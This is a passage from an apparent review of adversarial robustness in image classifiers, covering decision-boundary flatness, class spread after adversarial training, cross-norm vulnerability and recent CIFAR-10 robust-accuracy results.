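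Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, both between pairs of test images and near adversarial examples. Paiton and colleagues measured this at 50 boundary points, using smooth activation functions so that curvature was well defined. The difference in curvature between the networks was larger in the subspaces their attack found than in random ones. A flatter boundary should make the gradient at the image a better guide to the boundary normal, so attacks on these networks should meet the boundary closer to a right angle. The study did not measure that angle.

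Adversarial training also changed which classes lay across the boundary. For eight of the ten classes, it spread the nearby adversarial examples more evenly over other classes. Entropy, which measures this evenness, rose from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer but fell from 1.74 to 1.39 for ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, nearness to a class boundary depends less on similarity of meaning. This seems at odds with the more meaningful gradients of robust networks, but flatter boundaries may explain much of the change. A search in perpendicular directions can cross a single flat boundary only once, so later perturbations have to reach other classes.

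Some of the directions that remain adversarial point towards other real images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network without using its gradients. They moved each test digit towards every other test image, as far as the L-infinity limit allowed, and checked whether the network's label changed. This reduced accuracy to 90.6%, close to the 88.79% reached by the best gradient-based attack at the time.

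Robustness under one norm can also leave a network vulnerable under another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two concentric spheres. With radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the best boundary under the L2 norm is 1 away from every point on the inner sphere, but the best boundary under the L-infinity norm comes within an L2 distance of about 0.05 of some points. The same MNIST network, trained against L-infinity attacks, was only 35% accurate under L2 attacks.

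Recent results on CIFAR-10 show that even the more robust networks remain vulnerable to attacks that may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% accuracy under attack for the most robust of ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. That network therefore misclassifies about 29% of test images under attack, including any it gets wrong without one. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 27% to 64% for the networks it covers. The difference probably reflects which networks each paper selected, and neither paper establishes the best result on the leaderboard.

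*VanillaBench* also reports that robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than ordinary networks of the same design. The feature explanation predicts such a loss, but a robust boundary may also have to be more complicated than an ordinary one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a boundary between circles of radius 1 and 3 needs at least three straight pieces to separate them, and at least eight to withstand perturbations of length 0.9. A network that cannot form a complicated enough boundary may lose accuracy even if it keeps all its informative features.
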